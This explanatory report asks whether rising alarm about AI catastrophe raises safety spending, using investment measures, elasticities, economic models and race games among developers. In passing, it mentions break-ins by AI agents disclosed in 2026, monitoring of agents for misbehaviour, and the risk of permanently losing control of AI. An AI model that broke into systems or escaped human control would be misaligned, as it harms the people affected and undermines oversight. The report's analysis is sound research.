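# Does alarm about AI risk raise spending on AI safety?

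## What would count as alarm turning into safety spending?

AI safety spending is the money, working time and computing power that organisations use, and the delays they accept, to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. They could instead use these resources to build more capable systems or serve paying customers. Several of the people who make this choice have said publicly that AI could end in catastrophe, by which they usually mean a permanent loss of human control over AI systems or mass casualties from their misuse. It is less clear whether these fears change what their organisations spend on prevention.

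A company's leaders may think their technology is becoming more dangerous and still not spend more on safety. They may doubt that more spending would help, or believe that a careless competitor will build the same thing first unless they hurry. They may also say they are worried when they aren't.

The relevant actors are frontier developers, governments and donors. Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, train models at or near the most capable in the world and decide how much of their own budgets goes to safety. Governments pay for research and can also write rules that require companies to spend. Donors pay for work outside the companies. For example, *Expert Survey* (2025), a study of research priorities in AI reliability and security, records that the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and the investor Jaan Tallinn both funded Epoch AI, a non-profit that forecasts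 AI capabilities. Only developers can make some kinds of sacrifice, such as holding back a product.

Alarm here means a rise in an actor's estimate of how likely or how severe an AI catastrophe is. Someone who has put the chance at 20% for ten years is worried, but has not become alarmed. Safety investment is the money, staff, compute or accepted delay that an actor devotes to making AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Responsiveness is how much that investment changes for a given change in the actor's estimate.

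What counts as safety investment is open to dispute. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025), a philosophical paper, sets out a natural definition, under which a research project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from AI. The paper also reports that there is no consensus in practice about which topics qualify. It is also hard to tell from financial accounts what a project aims to do, which is one reason the measurements below are so rough.

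### Five forms of safety investment

Safety spending is easiest to compare between a company, a ministry and a foundation when it is measured in money. This measure can mislead when prices change. If salaries for safety researchers double, spending on them doubles even though the amount of work stays the same.

Safety staff can be measured by headcount or by hours worked, and *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes tracking both. Headcounts depend on who counts as a safety employee, which companies may dispute. The business intelligence firm Glass.ai used public profiles to count safety staff at four companies for *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, a column in the Indian newspaper Mint. Three of the companies called the estimates too low and declined to supply their own. Anthropic replied that safety was part of the work of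 all its key teams. Counting hours avoids some of this problem, since a researcher who spends two days a week on safety counts as two-fifths of a person. Automation makes both measures less reliable, because a laboratory whose AI agents do much of the research could get more safety work out of fewer people.

Compute is the computing power that developers use to train, study and run AI models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a laboratory that divides its compute among customers, safety research and capability research, which aims to make AI systems able to do more. Extra compute for safety has to come from one of the other two uses. Taking it from capability research delays new capabilities, but taking it from customers does not. Two developers could therefore report the same increase in safety compute when only one had delayed new capabilities.

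Running costs are the money spent to keep protections operating, such as software that watches AI agents for misbehaviour. OpenAI's new monitoring adds about 20% in compute overhead, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*. Unlike research, which leaves knowledge behind after the funding ends, monitoring protects only while someone pays for it. Its cost also grows with use, so a developer whose business doubles may have to spend twice as much on monitoring to stay as safe as before.

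Accepted delay is the time a developer gives up by holding back a training run or a release. It may never appear in a budget, although it can cost more than anything that does. Anthropic postponed the start of its next model's training from November 2026 to January 2027, a delay of at least six weeks. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January, moves 100 staff to safety work* reports, citing the chief executive's essay, that the leading American companies are often only a few months apart.

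Whether a delay counts also depends on how the time is used. Pacing means deliberately slowing capability gains so that safety work can keep up. IFP, a policy institute, proposes a version that would move resources out of risky automated research and into either safety and resilience work or the spread of AI into ordinary applications. A developer that chose the applications would slow its capability gains but might add nothing to safety research.

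These five forms overlap, so adding them together would count some things twice. For example, a safety researcher counts as staff, and their salary counts as money. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* suggests one common unit, the rate at which a developer progresses towards its goals compared with the rate if it ignored the danger from its own systems. A safety measure might then count as equivalent to a 20% slowdown of all the developer's labour and compute. This unit is more useful in theory than in accounting, because nobody observes how fast the developer would otherwise have progressed.

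### Level and share

An actor can raise its safety investment and, in the same year, give safety a smaller part of its attention. The safety share is safety investment divided by a stated total, such as research spending, research compute or technical staff. The figures in this example are invented:

| | Earlier year | Later year | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research budget | $10 billion | $30 billion | up 200% |
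| Safety share | 6% | 5% | down one point |
| Safety investment | $600 million | $1.5 billion | up 150% |
| All other research | $9.4 billion | $28.5 billion | up 203% |

This company could truthfully say that it had more than doubled its safety budget, even though safety's share of total spending had fallen. This can happen whenever the total grows fast, and frontier compute grows very fast. In Gan's main scenario, the stock of compute doubles every six months, so a laboratory that fixes its safety share at 5% doubles its safety compute in half a year even if nobody there has changed their mind.

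Whether the level or the share of safety spending matters more depends on how the safety problem grows. The level matters more for tasks of roughly fixed size, such as building a test that later models can reuse. But if each generation of models brings new hazards in proportion to its abilities, a constant level falls behind. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of an international meeting of AI scientists, is closer to the second case. It calls for accelerated investment in safety research to keep pace with commercially driven growth in capabilities. This is a reason to track the share, but it doesn't establish what the share should be.

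A share also means little without its denominator. Dean and Larsen's *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) includes a sample of the disclosure they want companies to publish. In it, 64% of compute goes to capability research, 4% to research with minimal effects on capability, and another 4% to classifiers that check for misuse, while the rest serves customers or sits idle. If all the non-capability research is safety work, the safety share is 4% of total compute, about 6% of research compute, or 8% of total compute with the classifiers included. A company could report 8% instead of 4% by changing its definition. Anthropic released a figure for one week of July 2026, which was 6% according to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026). That figure is a share of research and development compute and should be compared only with other shares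 of research and development compute.

### Responsiveness as an elasticity

Economists describe how strongly one quantity responds to another with an elasticity, a ratio of percentage changes. For safety spending it is:

responsiveness = percentage change in safety investment ÷ percentage change in estimated risk

For example, a developer's leaders might raise their estimate of the chance of a catastrophe from 10% to 15%. The elasticity uses the relative increase, which is 50%, rather than the increase of five percentage points. If safety investment rises by 20%, from $600 million to $720 million, the elasticity is 20 ÷ 50, or 0.4. At an elasticity of 1, investment would also have risen by 50%, to $900 million. A negative elasticity would mean that the developer cut safety investment as its leaders' estimate rose.

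Suppose belief at the company in the table changed by the same amount. Its safety investment rose by 150%, so the elasticity of its investment is 150 ÷ 50, or 3. Its safety share fell from 6% to 5%, a drop of about 17%, so the elasticity of its share is roughly −0.33. Had the company kept its share at 6%, it would have spent $1.8 billion on safety in the later year, $300 million more than it did. Most of the apparent response came from growth in the total budget, which investors funded. A researcher who reported only the elasticity of 3 would wrongly attribute that growth to alarm.

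For changes this large, the formula's result depends on the starting point (a move from 10% to 15% is a rise of 50%, but the move back is a fall of 33%). Economists often use logarithms to remove this asymmetry, and with them the company's elasticity is about 2.3 for the level of spending and −0.45 for the share. The ratio is undefined for an actor that starts from zero, such as a government funding its first safety programme. If people become more alarmed about how severe the harm would be without changing their estimate of its probability, the estimated risk has to be something like probability multiplied by expected harm.

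A low elasticity can have causes other than indifference. It may reflect low tractability, meaning that an extra unit of safety investment removes little risk. It may also reflect rival threat perception, which is an actor's belief about how close a competitor is, how careless it is and how bad its victory would be. Someone who learns that AI is more dangerous than they thought may also conclude that it would be worse for a rival to develop it first.

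### Why the two can move together without one causing the other

An actor's stated worry and its safety budget can rise together for many reasons other than the worry causing the spending.

Public statements are poor evidence of belief, because talk of danger can attract recruits, make a product seem more powerful or invite rules that burden competitors more. According to an analysis from Fudan University, Anthropic reportedly filed confidentially for a share listing days before it called for the industry to slow down, and outside observers connected its safety advocacy with managing its valuation. The timing doesn't show what the company's leaders believe, but it does mean that their words alone can't settle the question. Silence is equally hard to interpret, since a company's lawyers have reasons to keep its most pessimistic estimates out of print.

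Incidents are the obvious times to look for a response, but they are also the hardest to interpret. When an AI system does damage, its developer learns something about the danger and at the same time faces possible lawsuits, inquiries and nervous customers. Any of those pressures could raise safety spending even if the company's leaders had not changed their estimate of the risk of catastrophe. The same problem applies to the break-ins by AI agents that several developers disclosed between July and September 2026. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announes delay in training company's latest AI model* gives a dated list of them.

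Sorting distorts comparisons between companies, because people who fear AI tend to look for employers who share the fear. Dario Amodei, for example, left OpenAI and co-founded Anthropic in 2021 as a more safety-focused laboratory. According to Mint, he said OpenAI had become too commercial. If a hundred worried researchers moved from one company to another in this way, the second would have more alarmed staff and more safety work, and the first would have less of both. Alarm and safety work would be correlated across the two companies, even though nobody had become more worried and the industry's total safety effort had not changed.

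Alarm and safety spending can rise together without one causing the other, because more capable models both frighten people and earn the revenue that pays for larger budgets of every kind. Redwood Research adds that a developer with diminishing returns to its own capability will spend more on safety as it gets stronger, even if its beliefs don't change. Safety spending can also increase alarm, because a larger safety team finds more faults.

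Spending labeled as safety may also go to work that mainly improves capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) used that word for presenting capability improvements as safety advances. They gave each of a set of chat models a single capability score based on twelve standard tests, then checked how closely various safety benchmarks followed it. MT-Bench, a conversation test used to measure alignment with human preferences, had a correlation of 78.7% with capability, where they counted anything under 40% as low. A company could improve on such a measure just by training a bigger model. Ordinary product work, like making a chatbot follow instructions more reliably, can be counted as safety spending just as easily.

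Even without mislabelling, some work is hard to classify because it serves both safety and other goals. One respondent to the *Expert Survey* worried that forecasting how capabilities emerge, though useful for precaution, would also help people build dual-use systems. Securing a model against theft keeps it from dangerous people and also protects the company's trade secrets. Dean and Larsen count anything with a positive effect on capability as capability compute, however much it helps safety, though they concede that they can't give a crisp definition. Their rule makes cheating harder but leaves out some useful safety work.

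*Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of failures in AI agents, describes gains in safety and capability as only partially correlated. It finds that training aimed specifically at safe behaviour reduced vulnerability substantially more than general improvement would predict. So safety work can be funded separately from capability work, even if a budget heading doesn't reliably identify it.

### Evidence that would separate belief from pressure

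The best case that alarm raised safety spending would begin with a dated record of a change in belief, made before the spending decision. An internal forecast or a repeated staff survey could provide that record. A declaration of concern in the same announcement as the new budget is much weaker evidence, because the organization may have written it to justify the budget.

The baseline has to be measured before that date. If safety staffing was already growing by 5% a month, another 5% in the month after a shock isn't evidence that the shock had any effect. A single snapshot can't show that trend. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* is more useful because it counts safety workweeks from January to September 2026, starting well before the company's July incident. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes compute allocation as a regular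 public measure, monitored by outside evaluators. Dean and Larsen suggest a disclosure every two weeks, verified by an independent auditor. Either would give later researchers a baseline.

Comparing a developer with a similar one whose beliefs did not change helps to remove the effect of influences they share. Suppose developer A's leaders double their estimate of the risk, and its safety share rises from 4% to 7% over the following year. Developer B sells to the same customers under the same laws, and its leaders' estimate stays the same, but its share rises from 4% to 6%. Two of A's three percentage points then probably came from something the companies had in common, which leaves one that the change in belief could explain. This assumes that B was not reacting to A, which is a strong assumption for competitors. The comparison understates the effect of belief if B raised its share to match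 A, and overstates it if B cut back because A was already paying for the work and publishing it, which is called crowding out.

Finally, the spending should involve a sacrifice that the actor would rather have avoided. A company with no fear of catastrophe could still have good reason to fund monitoring that customers demand or research that improves the product. It would have less reason to give up months of its lead. But outside pressure can also force such a sacrifice, so the sacrifice alone doesn't show that alarm caused the spending. Anthropic's delay is an example. Amodei called the company's delayed launches costly, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, and said that no specific incident lay behind the postponed training. But *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) also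 describes mounting pressure on the whole industry in the preceding months.

The precautions an actor buys may be better evidence of alarm than the amount it spends. Redwood Research contrasts a developer that is worried about the risk but feels rushed by a competitor with one that responds to worry from regulators or the public. The first will choose whatever removes the most risk for its cost. The second will choose whatever satisfies the people pressing it, which may be a visible measure of little value. Expensive precautions that no outsider had asked for, or was likely to notice, would therefore be good evidence of conviction. They would not be conclusive, because well-informed employees with the power to quit could bargain for the same sensible precautions from an employer who believed in none of them.

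## How much should one actor's safety spending rise with its estimate of the risk?

If a developer's leaders double their estimate of the risk, they should sometimes leave the safety budget unchanged and sometimes raise it from nothing to a large sum. An unchanged budget therefore doesn't prove that they don't mean what they say. A model of a single decision-maker with no competitor shows when each response is right.

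### One decision-maker

Suppose the decision-maker puts the probability of a catastrophe at p, and the catastrophe would cost L. Each unit of safety spending removes roughly the same fraction, k, of whatever risk is left, so k stands for tractability. At k = 0.05, with spending in billions of dollars, the first billion removes about 5% of the risk, the second removes about 5% of the remainder, and so on. After spending x, the probability is p·e^(−kx), where e is the constant 2.718. The decision-maker wants to minimise the expected loss plus the spending:

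total cost = p·L·e^(−kx) + x

More spending is worthwhile as long as the next unit removes more than one unit of expected loss. The next unit removes k·p·L·e^(−kx), which shrinks as x grows. Setting this equal to 1 and solving for x gives the best amount to spend:

best spending = ln(pkL) ÷ k if pkL is greater than 1, and zero otherwise

The quantity pkL is the expected loss that the first unit of spending removes. If it is 1 or less, the first unit saves no more than it costs, and every later unit saves less than that. With a loss of 1,000, the formula gives these results:

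| Tractability (k) | Best spending at p = 5% | Best spending at p = 10% | Risk left after spending, starting from 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 10% |
| 0.02 | 0 | 34.7 | 5% |
| 0.05 | 18.3 | 32.2 | 2% |
| 0.10 | 16.1 | 23.0 | 1% |
| 0.20 | 11.5 | 15.0 | 0.5% |

At k = 0.05, doubling the risk estimate from 5% to 10% raises the best level of spending from 18.3 to 32.2, a 76% increase, or an elasticity of 0.76. The same doubling raises the best level from zero to 34.7 at k = 0.02, and leaves it at zero at k = 0.01. Three actors with these values of k could therefore believe the same bad news equally and rationally respond in three different ways.

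The proportional response also gets weaker as the actor's estimate of the risk rises. At k = 0.05, each doubling of the estimate adds 13.9 to the best spending. A second doubling, from 10% to 20%, raises it from 32.2 to 46.1, an increase of only 43%. A developer that already spends heavily on safety may therefore show a low elasticity without being careless. Changing the estimated severity of the catastrophe has the same effect, because p and L enter the formula only as a product.

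In this model, an actor with a higher initial estimate of the risk spends more to reach the same remaining risk. At k = 0.05, it spends until the remaining risk is 2%, whether it started from 5% or 10%. If its leaders later decide that the remaining risk is really 10%, they should spend more until it is back to 2%. Keeping the budget unchanged would make sense only if they had also come to doubt that safety work is effective, expected someone else to bear most of the loss, or had run out of money.

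### Tractability and fatalism

Low spending can mean that a problem is very hard or very easy. In the column for a 10% risk, the best spending is zero at the lowest tractability, rises to 34.7 as tractability increases, then falls to 15.0 at the highest, where a little money removes nearly all the danger. The best spending is at most 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss. With a 10% chance of losing 1,000, the expected loss is 100 and the ceiling is about 36.8. Gordon and Loeb found the same ceiling for information security in 2002, under broad assumptions about how spending reduces the chance of a breach. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies it to the budget for controlling AI agents and adds that the best amount is often far below the ceiling.

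A developer that sees a trusted safety technique fail may conclude both that catastrophe is more likely and that safety work is less effective. Suppose its estimate of the risk rises from 5% to 10% and its estimate of k, the effectiveness of safety work, falls from 0.05. If k halves to 0.025, the best spending rises from 18.3 to 36.7. This is more than if k had not changed, because less effective safety work requires more spending to reduce the risk by the same amount. If k falls to a quarter of its original value, the best spending is 17.9, slightly less than before the failure, and if k falls to a fifth, it is zero. A developer that becomes moderately pessimistic about safety work therefore has reason to spend more on it, and has reason to give up only if it becomes severely pessimistic.

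Fatalism can also mean believing that part of the risk is beyond anyone's control. If the leaders' estimate rises from 5% to 10% because they add five points of risk they consider unavoidable, the best spending stays at 18.3, since spending can't reduce the added risk.

Leaders who are unsure whether safety work helps can still have reason to spend on it. Suppose they put the risk at 10% and think there is a 25% chance that k is 0.05 and a 75% chance that safety work is useless. The first unit of spending then reduces expected loss by 1.25 units, and they should spend about 4.5 units in total. The formula leaves out what they would learn by trying, which could justify spending more.

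The model also treats safety investment as a single product with a single k. A developer might reasonably think that research is hopeless but that waiting would help. Alarm would then lead it to postpone training without changing its research budget.

### A recommended share of GDP

The economist Charles Jones applied a similar model to a whole country. In the model of Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, people divide their income between consumption and reducing the risk from AI. At the end of a period of about ten years, they face a one-time chance of extinction. Spending lowers that chance along the same exponential curve, but only down to a floor that no amount of money can reduce:

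extinction risk = (1 − φ)·δ₀ + φ·δ₀·e^(−αNx)

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the fraction of that risk that spending can remove, α is the effectiveness of spending, N is the number of people, and x is the amount each person spends.

The baseline sets δ₀ at 1% and φ at one half, and assumes that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. It values an average American's remaining life at $10 million, the usual figure in US government policy and about 180 times annual consumption per person. It gives no weight to future generations.

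With these assumptions, the best share is 15.8% of GDP in every year of the period. Halving the initial risk lowers the share to 8.3%, and doubling it raises the share to 23.2%. Spending therefore rises by about 90% when the risk doubles from the halved value to the original one, and by about 47% when it doubles again, so here too the proportional response weakens as the risk grows.

The recommended share again rises and then falls as tractability increases. It is 7.2% if spending a year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk and 12.5% if it removes 80%, both below the baseline. By contrast, the share always rises with φ, the fraction of the risk that spending can remove. It is 5.9% when φ is one-fifth and 20.8% when φ is four-fifths. Adding a future generation the size of the present population raises the baseline share to 29.5%.

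Jones also ran ten million simulations with randomly chosen assumptions, including an initial risk anywhere from 0% to 2%. The average recommendation was 8.1% of GDP. In 65.1% of the runs it was at least 1% of GDP, which Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, converts to more than $310 billion a year for the United States. In 33.1% of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or the spending did too little. When the initial risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7% and the share of runs with zero spending fell to 12.8%.

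The size of these shares is doubtful because the baseline fails a simple check. According to Jones's August 2025 slides, spending a year's GDP would reduce the risk from 1% to 0.75% in the baseline. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000 per person, but a year's GDP is about $85,000 per person. Even the first dollars spent, which do the most good, would return less than half of their cost. The error appears to be in the units, since the formula counts spending in ten-year periods but the value of life in single years.

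If so, each baseline share applies to a risk ten times higher than stated. The best spending in the model would be 8.3% of GDP at an extinction risk of 5%, instead of at a risk of 0.5%, and zero at a risk of 1%. Much of the case for spending would still hold, since the large survey of AI researchers that Jones cites has a median estimate of 5% or 10%, depending on the question. But it would no longer hold for people who think the risk is around 1%, and alarm would matter more, because raising one's estimate from 1% to 5% would raise the best spending from zero to 8.3% of GDP.

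Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach another large figure in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They ask what a social planner, an imaginary decision-maker who counts everyone's welfare, would pay to be certain that very powerful AI turned out well. Even at the lowest odds of disaster that AI experts give, the planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year, forever. This is the value of removing the whole risk, whether or not anyone knows how to do so, and is better read as an upper limit on what safety could be worth than as a budget. If money could remove only a small part of the risk, the planner would pay much less.

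### What a company leaves out

Jones calls his baseline selfish because it ignores future generations, but it still has everyone in the country sharing the spending and the benefit. A company that pays for safety on its own receives only part of the benefit. Its shareholders can lose no more than the value of their shares, however many people a catastrophe kills. Its leaders also risk their own lives and may care about other people's, but their private loss is still far smaller than the loss to society.

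The single-actor formula shows how much an actor's share of the loss matters. Suppose a catastrophe would cost society 1,000, the company would bear a quarter of that, and k is 0.05. At a risk of 5%, a planner would spend 18.3 and the company would spend nothing. At 10%, the planner would spend 32.2 and the company 4.5. Each further doubling of the risk adds 13.9 to both budgets, so the company's spending stays 27.7 below the planner's however high its estimate rises. A company that bore only a tenth of the loss would spend nothing until its estimate passed 20%, when the planner would already be spending 46.1.

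In these examples, the company has the same estimate of the risk and the same opinion of safety research as the planner, but it spends nothing because it has less at stake. More evidence of danger would eventually persuade it to spend something, but it would spend as much as the planner only if it had a larger stake in the outcome.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source, and that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. For example, a company whose chatbot insults a customer will probably hear about it and may lose the sale, but it has less reason to worry about making a small contribution to a disaster that investigators could never trace back to it.

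A company that makes its product safer may not be paid for all of the benefit, even when its buyers benefit directly. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a supply chain in which one provider sells a language model to several competing firms that build products on it. Competition generally pushes those firms to invest more in safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. The provider may invest too little, because the other firms and their customers keep part of the value that its safety work creates. The model covers harms such as toxic output, misinformation and malicious use, so it doesn't show how a provider would respond to a risk of extinction. But a provider that can't recover the full value of preventing everyday harms is unlikely to recover the full value of preventing a catastrophe that also hurts people outside the market.

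Making companies liable for the damage would raise their private loss, but a fine may be impossible to collect after a catastrophe. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) considers requiring a developer to deposit money, for example in escrow, before it deploys a very capable system. The developer would get the money back only after a safe deployment. In the paper's model, a larger deposit raises the value that the technology must reach before the developer chooses to deploy it, so the deposit improves safety by delaying deployment. Jones also raises the possibility of a tax on AI chips, which would fund safety research even if the companies did not want to.

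An actor's safety investment can also rise because its cost has fallen. Redwood Research expects a developer with diminishing returns to capability to invest more in safety as it gets stronger, because it loses less by giving up some speed. It adds that this effect is weaker in practice because capability advances spread to other companies through products, hiring, conversation and hacking. In the single-actor model, halving the cost of each unit of safety investment raises the amount bought as much as doubling the estimated risk does. At k = 0.05 and a risk of 5%, halving the cost would raise the best amount from 18.3 to 32.2 with no change in the risk estimate.

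### Where the extra compute comes from

This section has so far assumed that a unit of safety investment costs the same wherever it comes from. But what a developer loses by moving compute to safety depends on what that compute would otherwise have done. Gan's model compares taking compute from customers with taking it from capability research during a "takeoff period", in which AI goes from automating programming to outperforming the best human experts. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months, with 50% of compute going to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers.

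A regulator chooses a different split to minimise the chance that people permanently lose control of AI. It may reduce the services customers receive during the takeoff period by 11.5%, or about 2.1 months' worth, but it may not delay any capability milestone by more than 12 months.

Each percentage point of total compute taken from capability research delays the end of the period by about three days. This gives safety knowledge more time to build up before the most dangerous models arrive, so in the main scenario compute taken from capability research removes 25% more risk than the same amount taken from customers. But the delay also makes customers wait longer for better models, and for the extra compute they could use once capability research no longer needs it.

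The better source of extra safety compute therefore depends on how much compute customers could use after the takeoff period. Gan finds that capability research is the better source if they could use less than 63.5% of all compute, and that customers are if they could use more. If customers could immediately use everything that capability research released, they would have 95%, so the extra safety compute should come from them. If they could use no more than their original 45%, some of it should come from capability research. The threshold corresponds to a finishing premium of 34%, meaning that capability research is the better source if reaching the end of the period would increase customer services by less than that.

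If the regulator takes compute only from customers and keeps the split constant, safety's share rises from 5% to 14.8% and the probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 58%. If it makes the same total sacrifice but concentrates it early, giving safety more than a third of compute at the start, the probability falls to 51%. Early safety research is more valuable because its results protect every later stage, and customers lose less when models are weaker and compute is scarcer. When the starting probability is 25%, the early plan reduces it to 14%.

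These percentages come from a calibrated model. The 18 months and the 75% are from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut the 75% to 40%. The early plan lowers the probability to 43% if the pause would instead cut it to 30%, and to 58% if the pause would cut it only to 50%. Most of the result depends on how much a year of safety research reduces the chance of losing control of AI, which nobody has observed.

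Whether it is better to take compute for safety from customers or from capability research also depends on other assumptions. The main scenario assumes that the value of customer services grows with the square root of their quantity. If the value levels off much faster, capability research is the better source, and if it levels off more slowly, customers are. Both results hold however much compute customers could use later. Capability research is also the better source if it starts with more than 64% of compute, which Anthropic may already exceed, or if the regulator may cut customer services by more than about 30%.

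The starting probability of catastrophe doesn't affect the threshold. It doesn't affect the size of the sacrifice either, because Gan fixes the limit on lost services in advance. Responsiveness to risk is therefore zero by assumption, so the model can't show whether alarm should raise safety investment. But in the model, the same investment achieves more when the risk is higher. The early plan removes 24 percentage points of risk when the starting probability is 75% and 11 points when it is 25%. A regulator that could choose its own limit would therefore have good reason to set a higher one in the more dangerous case.

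That conclusion depends on safety research working. If safety research produced no knowledge, moving compute to it from capability research would increase the danger in Gan's model, because the developer would spend more months running dangerous systems. An alarmed regulator with no confidence in safety research would therefore do harm by shifting compute to it.

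## How does a rival change the effect of alarm?

A sole developer makes the world safer by slowing down, but a company with a rival may not, because the rival may build the same system first and take the risk anyway. The company's response to alarm therefore depends on what it expects the rival to do, and more alarm sometimes gives it a reason to speed up.

### A two-company game

Suppose two companies are competing to build the first very powerful AI system, and each chooses to be Careful or Fast. If there is no catastrophe, the winner gets 1 and the loser gets v, which may be negative. If there is a catastrophe, both get −D. Only a Fast winner can cause a catastrophe, and it does so with probability p. A Fast company beats a Careful one with probability w, and if both make the same choice, they are equally likely to win.

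Suppose the rival is Fast and w is 0.9. Out of 100 races, the company would win 50 by going Fast and 10 by being Careful. In the 10 races it still wins, being Careful removes the danger. This is worth p(1 + D) per race, since a catastrophe turns a payoff of 1 into −D. In the other 40 races, it hands the victory to a Fast rival. The chance of catastrophe in those races is still p, so the handover matters only when nothing goes wrong, and the company then gets v instead of 1. Careful is the better reply if the gain is larger than the loss:

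(1 − w) · p · (1 + D) > (w − ½) · (1 − p) · (1 − v)

Solving for p gives the risk above which the company should be Careful:

p > (w − ½)(1 − v) ÷ [(w − ½)(1 − v) + (1 − w)(1 + D)]

With D = 1, the thresholds are:

| Chance that a Fast rival beats a Careful company (w) | Rival's safe victory is half as good as winning (v = 0.5) | Rival's safe victory is worth nothing (v = 0) | Rival's safe victory is as bad as a catastrophe (v = −1) |
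|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 6% | 11% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 20% | 33% | 50% |
| 0.90 | 50% | 67% | 80% |
| 0.99 | 92% | 96% | 98% |
| 1.00 | never | never | never |

Suppose a company with v = 0 raises its estimate of p from 20% to 40%. It should switch from Fast to Careful if w = 0.75, but stay with Fast if w = 0.9, even though its alarm has risen by the same amount.

In the bottom row, the company is certain to lose the race if it is Careful. A Fast company will build the system either way, so the risk is p whether or not the company is cautious. Its choice affects only who owns the system if it works. As long as v is below 1, the company would rather own the system itself, so no value of p below 1 will make it slow down.

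A more severe catastrophe doesn't lower the threshold in the bottom row either, but it makes the threshold much lower when a Careful company has some chance of winning. At w = 0.9 and v = 0, for example, raising D from 1 to 9 lowers the threshold from 67% to 29%.

### How much trust caution requires

These thresholds assume that the rival is Fast. Against a Careful rival, going Fast creates a danger that would not otherwise exist. The company wins more often, but risks a catastrophe every time it wins. Careful is then the better reply if:

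w · p · (1 + D) > (w − ½) · (1 − v)

At w = 0.9, D = 1 and v = 0, this requires a p of only about 22%. Whatever its rival does, the company should be Fast if p is below 22% and Careful if p is above 67%. Between these values, it should make the choice it expects its rival to make.

If the company's estimate rises from 30% to 50%, its best reply to each choice by the rival stays the same, but it needs less trust in the rival to be Careful. At 30%, it should be Careful only if it thinks there is at least a 61% chance that the rival will be too. At 40% the required chance is 33%, and at 50% it is 17%. Alarm can therefore move a company from Fast to Careful if it moderately trusts its rival, but not if it trusts its rival very little.

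This is also a reason to expect alarm to have more effect when both companies share it. If only one company becomes alarmed, it needs less trust in its rival before it will be Careful, but it has no new reason to trust that rival. If both become alarmed and each knows the other is, each also has more reason to expect the other to be Careful.

### Enmity and the choice of a safety level

Real developers can choose among many degrees of caution. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which several teams each choose a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Each team also has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. The team with the highest value of c − s builds the first AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. Capability mostly decides the race when μ is high, but a team can gain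 a lot by skimping on safety when μ is low.

A team gets a payoff of 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is called enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers another team's success as bad as a disaster.

When everyone's capabilities are known, the leader's safety level depends on its lead over the second team, Δ, and on enmity, e. If the leader chooses safety level s, the second team could overtake it by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ, for a payoff of about s − Δ. Staying behind would give it (1 − e)s. The second team prefers to stay behind as long as s is no higher than Δ ÷ e, so that is the highest safety level the leader can choose without being overtaken. With a lead of 0.2, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.2 when enmity is 1, 0.4 when enmity is 0.5, and total safety when enmity is 0.2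 or less.

In the terms of the two-company game, enmity, e, equals (1 − v) ÷ (1 + D). If v is 0, raising the harm from a disaster, D, from 1 to 3 halves enmity from 0.5 to 0.25, and a leader with a lead of 0.2 doubles its safety level from 0.4 to 0.8. Alarm about how bad a disaster would be therefore makes these teams safer, because the rival's success looks better compared with a disaster. Alarm about how likely a disaster is has no direct equivalent here, because the winning team's choice of safety level, s, sets that probability.

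*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) applies the same model to a proposed agreement in which the winner must donate part of any enormous profits. The agreement works like a reduction in enmity because it narrows the difference between winning and losing, and the paper gives a formula for the reduction. Suppose the winner donates half of its prize to causes whose funding the companies regard as 20% as bad as a disaster. An enmity of 0.5 then falls to about 0.28, and a leader with a lead of 0.2 raises its safety level from 0.4 to 0.72.

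They also find that companies gain most from signing when the competition is most dangerous. A company that would never slow down alone might therefore respond to alarm by signing an agreement that takes effect only once every competitor has signed. The result depends on companies believing that the winner will pay, which is doubtful if winning makes a company powerful enough to disrupt the legal proceedings against it.

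### Why knowing more can raise the risk

Armstrong and colleagues compare teams that know nobody's capability, including their own, with teams that know only their own and teams that know everyone's. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams:

| Importance of skill (μ) and enmity (e) | No team knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Every team knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
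| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 1, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| μ = 1, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

The race is always safest when the teams have no idea where they stand. Each team then has to choose one safety level for every situation. Cutting safety helps a team only if the race turns out to be close, but it adds danger in every race the team would have won anyway.

If each team knows only its own capability, it can gamble only when it is weak. A disaster then requires a weak winner, so every team must be weak. If every capability is public, the leader gambles whenever the second team is close behind, even if both are very capable. As skill becomes more important, the chance that every team is weak falls much faster than the chance that the top two are close. Public information is therefore more dangerous than private information when μ is high.

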